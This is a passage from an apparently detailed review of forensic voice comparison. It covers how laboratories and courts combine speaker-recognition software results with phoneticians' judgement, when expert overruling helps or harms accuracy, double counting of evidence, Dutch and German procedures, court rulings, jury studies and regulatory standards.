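| 2 | Forms an opinion first | Provides a compulsory check afterwards | Written procedures |
| 3 | Forms an opinion after seeing the output | Informs the opinion | Written procedures |
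| 4 | Checks that the algorithm suits the evidence and runs correctly | Supplies the conclusion | Written procedures |
| 5 | Nothing | Supplies the conclusion | No conflict possible |

Reporting the machine result unadjusted is Level 4. Fusion is close to Level 4, but one input to the formula is a human judgement. Separate analysis falls between Levels 2 and 3, because the phonetician reaches a conclusion before seeing the score, but the score then helps determine what the laboratory reports.

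Letting an expert see the score first and overrule it freely combines the sequence of Level 3 with the discretion of Level 1, which no level in the scheme does. The weaknesses of this combination are that the score can sway the expert and that, as Swofford and Champod say of Level 1, no formal mechanism stops experts from improperly discounting an algorithm's result when it conflicts with their own opinion.

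Swofford and Champod recommend a short pilot at Level 1 and then, for fingerprints, a move to Level 2 or 3. They consider Level 4 technically possible but likely to unsettle practitioners, because fingerprint algorithms do not use every feature that examiners use. Speaker recognition software also leaves out features that examiners use, such as accent.

### Arguments for each procedure

Part of the case for leaving the machine result alone comes from outside forensic science. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that statistical methods were consistently more accurate than skilled professionals. Swofford and Champod also cite a later analysis of 136 studies, in fields such as medical diagnosis and parole, where statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. This advantage did not depend on how experienced the professionals were.

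Evidence-based medicine uses research to guide treatment, but its supporters still wanted doctors to use their own judgement when a patient was unlike the people studied. A phonetician can make the same argument about a caller with a heavy cold. The usual answer is that the practitioner should then find better data or not use the software. That works if somebody notices the cold before the comparison. If the phonetician notices it only afterwards, a laboratory that always reports the machine result cannot take it into account.

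Swofford and Champod add that people accept algorithms more readily when they keep some influence over the outcome. This may help a laboratory introduce software, but it gives a court no reason to think the adjusted result is more accurate. They also describe experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost confidence in it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A reviewer who remembers one software error may therefore overrule the software too often.

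Advocates of separate analysis can cite Durán and colleagues, who list agreement with results from other methods among the reasons an expert can give for trusting software. Such agreement is more valuable when the two methods use different information about the voices.

The case for expert review is that a phonetician can catch what the software misses. Jessen, Alexander and Forth, who worked at the German Federal Criminal Police Office and the company behind VOCALISE, presented phonetic analysis as a safeguard against misleading identifications. But an expert who can reverse the software's results may also reverse correct ones.

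Fusion limits that damage. With a weight of 0.3, a mistaken ratio of 1/1,000 from the phonetician would divide the machine's result by only about 8. Fusion also limits the phonetician's influence when the phonetician is right. If the phonetician finds that half of the questioned file contains another man's speech, no weight is appropriate, and the laboratory has to correct the file and start again.

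### When overruling improves the results

In Hughes and colleagues' 2022 test, the software had an equal error rate of 4.44%. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons would contain about 44 machine errors and 956 correct results. If a reviewer overturned 30% of the errors and 2% of the correct results, they would fix about 13 errors and add about 19, raising the total number of errors from 44 to 50. The total would rise even though the reviewer was 15 times as likely to overturn an error as a correct result.

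To find the point at which overruling starts to help, let e be the machine's error rate, a the share of errors the reviewer overturns and b the share of correct results the reviewer overturns. Overruling reduces the number of errors if:

a × e > b × (1 − e), which means a ÷ b > (1 − e) ÷ e

With 44 errors and 956 correct results, a reviewer must be at least about 22 times (956 ÷ 44) as likely to overturn an error as a correct result to avoid adding errors overall. A reviewer who overturns 30% of the errors can overturn no more than about 1.4% of the correct results.

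This is Bayes' rule applied to the reviewer. Before the review, the odds that a machine result is wrong are 44 to 956. An objection multiplies those odds by a ÷ b, and reversing the result makes sense only if the new odds are above 1. In the example they are 0.69, so only 41% of the overturned machine results were wrong.

The required ratio depends heavily on how good the software is.

| Machine error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to overturn an error |
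|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 4.4% | 22 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |

Overruling the software is most likely to help where the software performs badly, as it did in *OpenSVBench* when the two recordings came from different genres of speech. However, such recordings may also be difficult for the reviewer, and calibrating the software on suitable data might fix more errors than the reviewer could.

Letting a reviewer block results may be useful even if the reviewer isn't good enough to reverse them. If the laboratory reports no conclusion whenever the reviewer in the example objects, it withholds 13 errors and 19 correct results. Of the 968 results that remain, 31 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 4.4% to 3.2%. But the court never sees the 19 correct results, and some of them might have cleared a suspect.

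The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a false match is ten times as bad as a false exclusion, and 4.4% of the machine's matches are wrong, a reviewer who can overturn only matches would need a ratio of about 2.2. This is a serious argument for one-sided review, but criminal courts already protect defendants by requiring a high standard of proof. An expert who builds the same protection into the likelihood ratio without saying so makes that choice for the court.

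### Weakening a result instead of reversing it

The arithmetic so far treats every likelihood ratio as a yes-or-no answer, so a misleading ratio of 3 counts the same as one of 3,000. Cllr is fairer because it penalizes the second more heavily.

A reviewer who fully reverses a machine ratio can increase the penalty by as much as they can reduce it. For example, changing a ratio of 1,000 to 1/1,000 lowers the penalty by 9.97 if the machine was wrong and raises it by the same amount if the machine was right.

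If the reviewer instead lowers the ratio from 1,000 to 100, the penalty falls by 3.31 if the machine was wrong and rises by only 0.013 if it was right, so the possible gain is about 256 times the possible loss. A phonetician who hears something worrying will therefore often do better by weakening the result than by reversing it.

The size of the reduction should depend on how informative the observation is. Dividing by 10 is correct if, among pairs with similar machine scores, the worrying feature is ten times as common in different-speaker pairs as in same-speaker pairs. Hardly anyone has measured these frequencies, so the phonetician would have to guess. A laboratory could instead set the reduction in advance for specific features, such as raised voices, and test whether it improves Cllr.

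### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between the two methods can be as hard to handle as disagreement. Suppose the machine's likelihood ratio is still 200, but the phonetician now finds similarities that give a ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2,000. With prior odds of 1 to 50, this raises the probability that the suspect is the caller from 80% to 98%.

If the phonetician's ratio of 10 comes entirely from vocal tract resonances that the software has already measured, the second analysis adds no new evidence. The correct ratio is still 200, and multiplying the two gives 2,000, which is ten times too high. Multiplying counts the same evidence twice, like counting one witness as two because two police officers both wrote down the statement.

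As with formant measurements, the phonetician's finding should count only for what it adds among pairs of recordings with a similar machine score. If the finding partly overlaps with the score, it might add a factor of 2, raising the ratio from 200 to 400. That factor has to come from many other pairs that both the software and a phonetician have judged. An expert can't work it out by listening harder to the two recordings in the case.

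Morrison and colleagues also say that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if they all address the same pair of hypotheses. For example, suppose the caller has a northern accent and the laboratory calibrates the software only with northern men. Everyone in that population has the accent, so it doesn't help identify which of them made the call. But if the phonetician compares the caller with men from the whole country, where one in ten has the accent, the shared accent appears to give a ratio of 10. The product of 2,000 then combines ratios that address different pairs of hypotheses.

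The court may add to the problem by taking the accent into account before the expert testifies, which it does if the prior odds of 1 to 50 already refer to northern men. The phonetician and the person who runs the software therefore need to agree on the relevant population before either begins, even if they keep their results from each other.

### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) analyses the voices separately and then combines the results. NFI's *Vergelijkend Spraakonderzoek door mens en machine* (2025), a one-page diagram, starts with four questions about the recordings: whether there is enough good audio, whether the speech is normal, whether the institute can work with the language, and whether the recordings are similar enough to compare. If the material passes, it goes to both the software and human examiners. The diagram includes two examiners and a "blind"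 analysis.

NFI's *Vergelijkend Spraakonderzoek* (2016) describes a human auditory-acoustic analysis and, where possible, a blind grouping task. One practitioner prepares the recordings for this task, and a colleague sorts them by speaker without knowing where they came from.

NFI's technical supplement *Automatische sprekervergelijking* (2021) describes the institute's automatic method. The examiner first tests the software on recordings that match the case. If the scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs largely overlap, the examiner reports that the material is unsuitable for automatic comparison. If there are five questioned calls, the examiner carries out the whole procedure five times, because the examiner cannot assume that one person made all five.

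The examiner then repeats the analysis with slightly different choices, such as fewer test speakers or another selection of the suspect's recordings. If the reruns for the drug call gave ratios of 150, 200 and 350, the examiner would take the result to be in the hundreds. If they gave 5, 200 and 3,000, the result would depend too much on the examiner's choices, and NFI would treat it with more caution. Reruns can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as using test speakers with the wrong accent.

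Finally, the experts combine the two results into one verbal conclusion. They have no formula for this and decide in each case how much each method should count, based on five considerations:

- how suitable the recordings are for each method
- how well the test recordings match the conditions of the case
- how familiar the human examiner is with this type of speech
- how stable the machine result was in the reruns
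- how thoroughly each method has undergone testing and validation

These considerations also have to settle disagreements between the machine and the phonetician. The machine's result of 200 should count for more if the test recordings closely match the drug call and the reruns agree. If the caller shouts and the phonetician knows the local accents well, the phonetician's conclusion should count for more. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice*, by Van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld, treats conflicting results as an important issue in its own right and also covers an appeal ruling on the combined approach.

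Weighing the quality of each method is better than trusting whichever result seems more plausible. But two experts could apply the same five considerations and reach different conclusions, and the final phrase alone would not reveal that the methods had disagreed. The experts could assess every consideration except the stability of the reruns before seeing a result. Writing down the weights at that point would keep the results from influencing them.

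The evidence that combining human judgement with software helps is also stronger for faces than for voices. NFI's *Automatische gezichtsbeeldvergelijking* (2022) cites research in which adding software to human judgement clearly improved the accuracy of face comparison, but the supplement on voices makes no such claim.

### The German procedure

As Wagner explains in *Examples of Casework in Forensic Speaker Comparison* (2019), experts at the German Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) treat the software's result as one feature of the voice among many, not as a separate method. They group the other features under speech and language, voice, and manner of speaking. For each feature, they assess how similar the recordings are, how typical the shared values are, and how well the feature generally separates speakers. They then weigh all the features together without a formula.

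In a case of illegal financial transactions, the experts had more than a minute of telephone speech from each speaker. They began with the traditional analysis and found that both recordings had traces of an eastern German dialect, a drawn-out "tschüs" (goodbye), unusually fast speech, and a monotonous, slightly nasal and breathy voice. The experts then ran an i-vector system, which gave a likelihood ratio of 100,000 in favour of the same speaker.

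How the speaker says goodbye probably overlaps very little with the software's score, since the software doesn't analyse it. But nasality changes the spectrum that the software measures, so counting it in full alongside the score would count some of the evidence twice. Experts who weigh features informally can allow for this overlap, but nobody else can check how much they allowed.

Wagner accepts that a very rare greeting can outweigh the software's result, especially when that result is nearly neutral. For example, if a shared greeting has a likelihood ratio of 50 and the software gives 1/3, the combined ratio is about 17, which favours the same speaker. If the software gives 1/10,000, the combined ratio is 1/200, which still points clearly to different speakers.

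This reasoning holds only if extreme machine results are trustworthy. Wagner reports that the BKA had validated its system on forensic recordings, but does not give the range of ratios from that validation. Under the 2021 consensus, that range would have to support a ratio of 100,000 before the experts weighed it against anything else.

The BKA also reaches conclusions in cases where software would have little speech to analyse. In one drug case, the questioned speakers' recordings contained 5 to 17 seconds of speech each and the suspect's contained 1 to 9 seconds. The experts reported a high degree of identification because all the recordings shared an Albanian accent with the same peculiarities, similar grammatical errors, a harsh, creaky voice and an unusual combination of filler phrases. A laboratory that reports only validated machine results would probably have had to decline this case.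 The experts gave the court an answer, but without a measured error rate for recordings this short.

In another case, the defence suggested that the suspect's brother had made the calls. The questioned speakers and the suspect switched constantly between German and Arabic and used youth slang, while the brother did neither in 13 recordings. An expert in Arabic also found that the brother spoke a different dialect. Results from software calibrated on unrelated men would not have addressed the defence's suggestion, because the relevant population consisted only of the brother.

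At the BKA, a second expert examines the results and opinions in every case. The BKA also takes part in tests between laboratories, and its method has been accredited since 2008. In 2019 the BKA still expressed conclusions as the probability that the speakers were the same, although its experts reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios.

### Testing the whole procedure

Neither NFI's supplement nor Wagner's paper gives an error rate for the combined conclusion, the only figure from which a court could judge how reliable that conclusion is. A validation report for the software is not a substitute for that error rate. Morrison and colleagues limit their consensus to systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios from data, measurements and statistical models. Once a phonetician changes the likelihood ratio, the result comes from a different system that includes the phonetician.

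Swofford and Champod distinguish between validating an algorithm in general and verifying that it works with a particular laboratory's staff, training and protocols. For a combined procedure, verification has to include the rule for settling conflicts. The laboratory can use the test proposed earlier for measuring the effect of seeing a score, which mixes recordings of known speakers into casework, as long as the phoneticians apply the laboratory's conflict rule to reach their final conclusions. Someone who took no part in the analysis should compare the results with the right answers.

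If the final conclusions have a higher Cllr than the machine results, the phoneticians have made the evidence worse. The test also shows how many of the machine's errors they corrected and how many of its correct results they made wrong, and both figures are needed for the overruling condition.

Good software makes few errors, so collecting enough of them takes a long time. At an error rate of 4.4%, the laboratory would need 1,000 pairs to obtain 44 errors. At ten hours per pair, the phoneticians would spend 10,000 hours, or about five working years. *Validation of forensic voice comparison by human analysts using the auditory-acoustic approach* lists time and money among the barriers to testing human analysis alone that practitioners already cite.

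The laboratory can avoid most of this work by running the software on all 1,000 pairs first. The phoneticians then analyse only the 44 errors and a random sample of the correct results, and the laboratory adjusts the totals to match the real error rate. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors must not wrongly reverse more than 1.4% of correct results. To show this with 95% confidence, the sample needs about 216 correct results, with none wrongly reversed. Adding the 44 errors makes 260 pairs, or 2,600 hours of work. Ten phoneticians could share this at 260 hours each, but the result would then describe the group rather than any individual.

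Machine errors would make up 17% of these pairs, far more than in normal work. Phoneticians who noticed this might start to distrust the software, as the Brno engineers seem to have done. The laboratory should therefore spread the test pairs over many months of ordinary cases.

The same test can estimate the likelihood ratio for a verbal conclusion. Suppose the laboratory also tests its procedure on 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker pairs chosen at random, and reports "strong support" for the same speaker in 40 of the same-speaker pairs and one of the different-speaker pairs. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of about 40, whereas ENFSI reserves it for ratios of at least 1,000. The estimate is very uncertain because only one different-speaker pair received that conclusion, but it reflects how the phoneticians and the software work together, including any evidence they count twice.

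A laboratory would also have to repeat the test when it changes its software. NFI expects that replacing its system would barely change how it uses software in casework. The steps an examiner follows may stay much the same, but the right weights could change a great deal. Suppose a reviewer is 30 times more likely to overturn an error than a correct result. If the software has a 4.4% error rate, this reviewer would reduce the number of errors. If an upgrade cut the rate to 1% and the reviewer carried on as before, the reviews would add more errors than they removed.

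## How courts, judges and jurors use machine and combined evidence

Courts must rule on voice comparisons even when nobody can give them an error rate for the whole procedure. In a jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert, and the jury then decides how much weight to give the evidence. Judges have set very different conditions for admitting this evidence, and some would admit a weak report but exclude a well-tested one.

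### Rulings in Northern Ireland and England

In *R v O'Doherty* (2002), Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal held that the prosecution should not rely on auditory analysis unless the expert had also done an acoustic analysis. Robson and McDougall link the ruling to the criticism that an analyst who only listens often has to rely on an impression of similarity.

The rule concerns the type of method, not its accuracy. The vowel and pitch measurements that Enzinger and Morrison tested for the Australian tax calls would count as acoustic analysis, yet they performed little better than a useless method. An expert can therefore satisfy *O'Doherty* with measurements that provide little evidence of who was speaking.

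The English courts did not follow this approach. In *R v Flynn and St John* (2008), the Court of Appeal heard the cases of two men serving 13 years for conspiracy to commit robbery. Police officers who had dealt with the men said they recognised their voices on a very poor covert recording, but nobody had recorded how the officers listened to it. According to Robson and McDougall, the court called for "great caution and great care" with such evidence and said expert analysis was always desirable. The court did not think it "possible or desirable" to require acoustic analysis as well, so an English expert may still testify from listening alone.

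The court in *R v Slade* (2015) was less receptive to software. The defence wanted to use Batvox, a commercial speaker recognition system, to show that the defendant was not the man on a covert recording. The result had to be especially convincing because the defence offered it as fresh evidence on appeal. The court found that the technology had not been tested rigorously enough and that nobody had adequately explained how it worked. It allowed the appeal on other grounds and left open whether later software might be admissible.

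This result called for caution because noise, distance from the microphone and changes of voice mostly lower the likelihood ratio. A low ratio from a covert recording is therefore weak evidence of innocence unless the software has done well on similar recordings. But the court's objections would apply equally to a phonetician who has never taken a blind test and who weighs features without a formula. Morrison (2018), in *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales*, concluded that the courts had reasoned inconsistently. He recommended that they ask every expert, whatever the method, for suitable data and for test results under the conditions of the case.

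*Slade* is also a poor guide to current software. A version of Batvox in use in 2015 relied on i-vectors, which did far worse than neural systems in the comparison by Harrington and colleagues. Even so, attempts to use automatic speaker recognition in the criminal courts had not yet succeeded when Robson and McDougall wrote, after a further appeal ruling in 2023.

### American admissibility hearings

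Judges in United States federal courts apply criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). They consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court added that the method must be sound for the particular conclusion the expert drew. Some states still use an older test based only on general acceptance.

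A finding that voiceprints were generally accepted could mean little, because it depended on whom the judge counted as the field. Judges who counted only people experienced with the technique found that it was generally accepted, while judges who included other speech scientists found that it was not. Practitioners' standards can also be a poor guide to reliability. In *State v. Forty* (2009), Vermont's highest court upheld the exclusion of a voiceprint comparison because the examiner had used eight words and the practitioners' own standard required ten, but using ten would not have made the method reliable.

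*United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism case in New York, led to a hearing about a combined report. An expert had compared a defendant's voice with an internet video of a man wearing a bandana over his mouth and with two intercepted mobile phone calls. The speakers mixed Swedish, Somali and Arabic, although one of the calls contained no Swedish. For the video and the longer call, the expert listened, measured pitch and speaking rate, compared formants with those in 500 other recordings, ran the Batvox software, and weighed the results together. For the shorter call, he used only Batvox.

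He gave his conclusions on a nine-level scale, where 0 means the evidence supports neither side and +4 means a likelihood ratio of at least a million. He did not report the software's ratios to the court. The table compares those ratios with the strength he assigned to them.

| Questioned recording | Software's likelihood ratio | Matching level | Level the expert gave the software's result | Final level, all methods |
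|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, first run | 35 | +1 | +2 | |
| Video, second run | 158 | +2 | +4 | +3 |
| Longer call | 42 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Shorter call | 1/3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest change was from 158 to "extremely strong support". With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 158 gives a 14% probability that the defendant is the speaker, and a ratio of a million gives 99.9%. The expert said he had drawn on his experience with mismatched recordings and on his phonetic analysis. In cross-examination, he agreed that the court would have to take his word that his figure was better than the software's. He also combined the raised result with the phonetic analysis he had used in raising it, counting some of the evidence twice.

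His adjustments all favoured the prosecution. He raised every result that supported a match and discounted the only result against a match because the recording was poor. He also reran the video comparison after adding recordings meant to compensate for the difference in recording conditions, and the ratio rose from 35 to 158. He disclosed both runs, and the change may have been a real improvement, but nobody can rule out that seeing the first result prompted him to make it.

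The comparison data also had a problem. The expert defined the relevant population as young men in the Stockholm area who spoke Somali and fluent Swedish, and estimated that only 10 to 20 such speakers were among some 11,000 reference recordings. The software chose 45 of those recordings, and most of the 45 were probably of men without a Somali accent. The software could therefore have treated an accent common to the whole relevant population as a sign that two recordings came from the same man.

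The prosecution mostly defended the software. It cited good results in a NIST evaluation and listed 55 organisations that owned Batvox. However, the developer had entered a research system in that evaluation, not the commercial version, and the expert's conclusions depended more on his own judgement than on either system. No one had tested the software and his judgement together. The expert had worked on 350 to 400 cases and, as far as he knew, had never received the results of a blind test.

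The case ended in a plea agreement shortly after the hearing, so the judge never ruled. The cross-examination still shows how much a lawyer can uncover by asking for the software's original output.

Unsuitable data remains a problem even when the software's number is reported directly. *The impact in forensic voice comparison of lack of calibration* (Morrison, 2018) examines a 2017 case from New South Wales. The practitioner used a statistical system of the oldest type that Harrington and colleagues tested, and reported no tests under the conditions of the case. He modelled the suspect with the known recording and everyone else with high-quality recordings made under different conditions. If a questioned recording shares the known recording's distortions, software set up like this may find a match partly because of those distortions, whoever is speaking.

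### Dutch and Italian courts

Dutch courts receive combined evidence from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and the Hague Court of Appeal ruled on a combined comparison in 2019. Courts usually ask the institute whether the same person speaks in both recordings. The institute reports only how much better the findings fit one hypothesis than the other, and a judge can easily mistake this for an answer to that question.

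In Italy, much of the dispute is about whether courts should receive a number. Cenceschi and Meluzzi (2023) explain that the audio usually comes from hidden recorders or spyware, and more recently from WhatsApp messages. They think experts and judges misunderstand each other mainly because these recordings fall short of the good audio that phonetic analysis requires. In 2026, they and Dani described reports that rely on software alone and courts that prefer a number. They argued for combining the software with an expert's analysis and giving the conclusion on a verbal scale.

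A verbal scale has some advantages when recordings are bad. A ratio of 158 looks exact, but a different choice of comparison speakers might have produced 40 or 600. A phonetician can also take account of a dialect word that the software doesn't analyse. The usual objection is that verbal judgements are harder to validate, because each test takes a person many hours. *Ahmed* also shows how poorly a phrase can match the number behind it, since 158 would be only "moderately strong" support on the ENFSI scale.

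The objection is right about the drawback, but it does not justify a report based on software alone if nobody has tested the software on similar intercepts. The software's ratio would then be as unvalidated as the phrase. A court can ask for both the software's ratio, with its test results, and a separate verbal conclusion from the phonetician, with any blind test results.

### What jurors make of the number

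Suppose a juror thinks there is a 1% chance that the suspect made the drug call, and the expert reports a likelihood ratio of 50. This should raise the juror's estimate to about 34%. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy mistakes the ratio for the odds that the suspect is the caller, and would put the chance at 98%. The correct and mistaken statements of what the ratio means differ by only a few words, so a lawyer summing up may slip from one to the other without noticing.

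Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, tested how forensic testimony affects verdicts. They gave 897 people recruited online a written account of a shop robbery trial in which a single piece of forensic evidence, either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, linked the defendant to the crime. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the judge's instructions mentioned error rates for only some participants.

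The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with the fingerprint as with the voice. At that ratio, if half of the participants convicted on the fingerprint, about one in eight would convict on the voice. Information about error rates reduced guilty votes when a fingerprint expert declared a match. It made no difference when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, or for voice evidence in either form.

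CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, observes in its summary of the study that jurors trust new techniques less even when they are more reliable. It recommends clearer instructions from judges and better explanations of the limits of the evidence. For voices, though, the jurors' doubts may have been sensible. The strongest evidence for a match in the call-centre validation had a likelihood ratio of about 5,000. If 10,000 men could have committed the robbery and a voice is the only evidence, that ratio gives a 33% probability that the defendant is the robber, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

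The experiment cannot show how many people understood the likelihood ratio. In the example with the drug call, a juror who correctly reaches 34% and a juror who ignores the expert and stays at 1% would both vote "not guilty". To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask jurors for a probability before and after the testimony and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule predicts. The participants also read the evidence alone, whereas real jurors see the expert questioned and discuss the case together.

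Real jurors may also compare the voices themselves. In *Khan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal declined to forbid this and relied on a clear direction from the judge. Robson and McDougall call the practice hugely unreliable, especially if jurors already know of other evidence against the defendant. The University of York's English Language Toolkit resource *jury service* reports a study in which context affected whether people judged two samples to be from the same speaker. It adds that attitudes to an accent may make a suspect seem more or less likely to be guilty. A juror's own comparison, made just after hearing an expert support a match, is therefore not an independent check on the expert.

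### When an expert endorses the machine

An expert who checks the software's result could protect a court from relying on it too much. For example, a phonetician might tell the jury that the caller was whispering, that the software performs badly on whispers, and that a low likelihood ratio therefore means little. This gives the jury a specific reason to discount the result, and the other side can dispute that reason.

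A general endorsement is much weaker evidence. The reviewer in the earlier example objects to 30% of the software's errors and 2% of its correct results, and so approves 70% of the errors and 98% of the correct results. That reviewer's approval therefore raises the odds that a result is correct by a factor of only 1.4. Jurors who hear that an experienced phonetician has examined the recordings and agrees with the software will probably give that approval much more weight.

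Garrett and colleagues' results do not suggest that jurors are overawed by voice evidence, but the experiment did not compare a machine result on its own with one that a human expert had endorsed. In *Ahmed*, the expert clearly added weight to the machine's result by presenting a ratio of 158 as if it were a million or more. Until someone tests how an expert's endorsement affects jurors, it would be safer for experts to say what they checked, what they could have missed, and whether they had seen the software's result first.

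### Reasons to trust software that nobody can explain

The judges in *Slade* wanted to know how the software worked, but nobody can say what each internal value in a neural network stands for. Durán and colleagues argue that a court can do without this knowledge. People act on a weather forecast without understanding the physics because they have reasons to think the forecasting service is usually right. On this view, which they call computational reliabilism, a court can likewise be justified in accepting a likelihood ratio if it comes from a reliable process.

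They divide the grounds for reliability into three types:

- **Technical:** validation, test data that represent the case, stable results when the analyst repeats the comparison with other samples, and carefully built software.
- **Scientific:** knowledge that the task is possible at all. Everyday experience shows that voices carry information about who is speaking.
- **Social:** peer review, debate among experts, accepted standards, and certified practitioners.

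Their main example is a 2016 study that claimed a neural network could tell criminals from other people by their faces with 89.51% accuracy. The researchers could have explained the output by pointing to the facial features the network used, but there is no scientific basis for reading criminality from a face. The photographs of criminals came from the police and the others from the web, so the network may have learned to recognise the source of a picture. Neither the high accuracy nor an explanation was a good reason to believe the output.

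Research on voices supports the claim that explanations are a weak safeguard. The CoLMbo-SV system produced reports that read like a phonetician's reasoning but did not explain its verdicts. A court that insisted on an explanation might admit that system and exclude a well-validated one that gave only a number. Phoneticians can't fully explain how they recognise a creaky voice either, but a lawyer can ask them which passages they relied on.

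The theory is weaker on how a court should weigh the grounds. The social ones are the easiest for judges and jurors to assess, and in *Ahmed* there were many. The expert cited 41 references, had handled hundreds of cases and claimed that most practitioners agreed with his approach, and dozens of organisations owned the software. But there was no test of his procedure under the conditions of the case. Voiceprint examiners also had standards, certificates and colleagues who accepted their work.

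Durán and colleagues warn that a few indicators may have too much influence, and they could reply that a court should look at all the grounds together. But where a company keeps details of its software secret, they suggest giving more weight to social grounds, with experts having a say in the final decision. The expert's reputation would then replace technical evidence that the court lacks, which is when an endorsement is most likely to mislead. A court can demand a test on suitable recordings even for secret software, because the test does not require access to the code.

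A generally reliable process can also be wrong about a particular speaker, as the software was about the man who spoke differently to his mother. Validation on recordings like those in the case reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Validation also cannot reveal that the analyst chose the wrong accent if the analyst made the same choice in calibration.

Courts therefore need an explanation of the human choices more than of the network. They need to know which speakers the analyst chose, which passages someone cut, and why the expert changed the result. Durán and colleagues agree that experts must be able to justify such choices to the judge. They also acknowledge a legal objection that their theory cannot settle, which is that evidence of reliability will not be enough if the European right to a fair trial requires methods that people can explain.

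### Questions for a lawyer to ask about a combined report

1. **What did the software give before anyone interpreted it?** Ask for the likelihood ratio from every run, including those the expert discarded, and for the reason for each new run.
2. **Who else could have been speaking?** Check that the phonetician and the software used the same population, and that it includes anyone the defence has named.
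3. **How many of the comparison speakers fit that population?** The total size of the database is irrelevant if almost nobody in it has the caller's accent. Ask how closely the recordings match those in the case.
4. **How did the software perform on such recordings?** Ask for the Cllr, and whether the validation supports a ratio as extreme as the one in the case.
5. **What did the phonetician know, and when?** Dated notes should show whether the phonetician reached a conclusion before seeing the software's result, and whether the police had described the other evidence.
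6. **How did the two results become one?** Ask for the written rule and its date, and for the conclusion that each method would have supported alone.
7. **Which findings could both methods have picked up?** An expert who counts formants or a nasal voice in full alongside the software's score should explain why that is not double counting.
8. **Would the expert have raised the same doubt about the opposite result?** If poor sound was a reason to set aside a low ratio, it should also have been a reason to distrust a high one.
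9. **Has anyone tested this expert with this software and this rule?** Ask how many different-speaker pairs the test contained, and how often the expert wrongly supported a match.
10. **What range of likelihood ratios does the verbal conclusion stand for?** Ask whether it comes from test results or from experience, and have the expert state it as a comparison of how probable the findings are under each hypothesis.
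11. **Did anyone check whether the questioned voice was synthetic?** A close match cannot rule out a clone of the suspect's voice.

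## What standards and laws say about human review

Often, no rule requires a laboratory to test an expert's review of the software. Most standards for speaker comparison cover either the software or the phonetician, and few cover the two together. The European Union's law on artificial intelligence requires human oversight of some systems, but not evidence that the overseer makes the results more accurate.

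Kelly and Alexander told the 2026 IAFPA conference that automatic speaker recognition has no unified standards. Their company supplies VOCALISE to forensic laboratories in more than 30 countries, and in their experience users still have difficulty defining the two hypotheses and finding suitable comparison recordings.

### ENFSI and ISO

ENFSI has separate documents for software and for speaker comparison in general. Its 2015 guidelines cover automatic methods and "semi-automatic" ones, in which a phonetician supervises the measurements and software compares them. Laboratories must validate the system under the conditions of the case, so a person has to choose data and check performance. A phonetician's opinion about the finished result is a different method, and the guidelines set no test for it. The guidelines predate neural systems, and Kelly and Alexander find them very helpful but in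 need of an update.

ENFSI's 2022 manual on speaker comparison describes how experts analyse individual features of speech and then combine the analyses into an overall conclusion. The passage that Kirchhübel and colleagues quote requires laboratories to validate new methods of analysing a feature, but does not require them to validate the step that combines the analyses. Under that passage, a laboratory that treats the software's result as one feature among many, as the German Federal Criminal Police Office does, would have to validate the software but not the expert's judgement of how much its result should count.

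IAFPA's *Guidance* for members who do casework also lists ISO 21043, a five-part international standard dated 2025. It applies to forensic science in general, from the recovery of an item to the final report, and has no special rule for voices. A laboratory can follow it whether or not a phonetician reviews the score. The same list includes ENFSI guidance on validating instrumental and human-based methods, which gives laboratories a general model to start from if they want to test their reviewers.

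### England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is the second version of the statutory Code for England and Wales, in force since 2 October 2025. It classes speaker comparison as "speech and audio analysis", an activity to which the Code does not yet apply. Experts therefore need no accreditation to compare voices, with or without software, and the Code neither requires nor forbids human review. Experts who compare fingerprints, footwear marks or handwriting must comply with the Code.

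The Code covers a small part of the preparation. Laboratories normally have to meet its requirements when they extract or convert audio. When the work is for a speaker comparison, they do not need accreditation if they notify the Regulator and follow the Code's general rules on governance. In the drug case, some of the Code's rules would apply to the laboratory that prepares the call, but none would apply to the phonetician who overrules the software. The Code also does not cover case review, which includes checking another expert's work for the defence.

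Experts must not imply that a speaker comparison complies with the Code, but they may state that the Code does not apply to it. The Regulator can issue guidance on any forensic activity, but can use its powers to investigate and intervene only where the Code applies.

Earlier rules were formally stricter. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Speech and audio forensic services* (2016), which the Code has replaced, required accreditation to ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, for any testing of speech or audio. In a memorandum on version 2, the Forensic Science Regulator (2025) explained that some activities no longer have to comply because a suitable regulatory model has yet to be developed. Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) expects regulation to expand into speech and audio analysis later.

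Kirchhübel and colleagues cite a practice direction that lets criminal courts consider the quality of the expert's data and the validity of the expert's methods. A judge could use it to ask for a test of the whole procedure, including the human review, but it does not require laboratories to have done such a test in advance.

Kirchhübel and colleagues also give the most practical account of an adequate review. They suggested blind confirmation by a second examiner, and that Kirchhübel's reviewer ask whether the analyst had chosen suitable features, missed any, used appropriate tools, described the voices correctly, and drawn a justified conclusion. A reviewer of a combined report could ask the same questions and add some about the software's data and calibration. The answers would show whether the work was careful, but wouldn't establish whether the review made the conclusion more accurate.

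### The United States after OSAC's speaker recognition group

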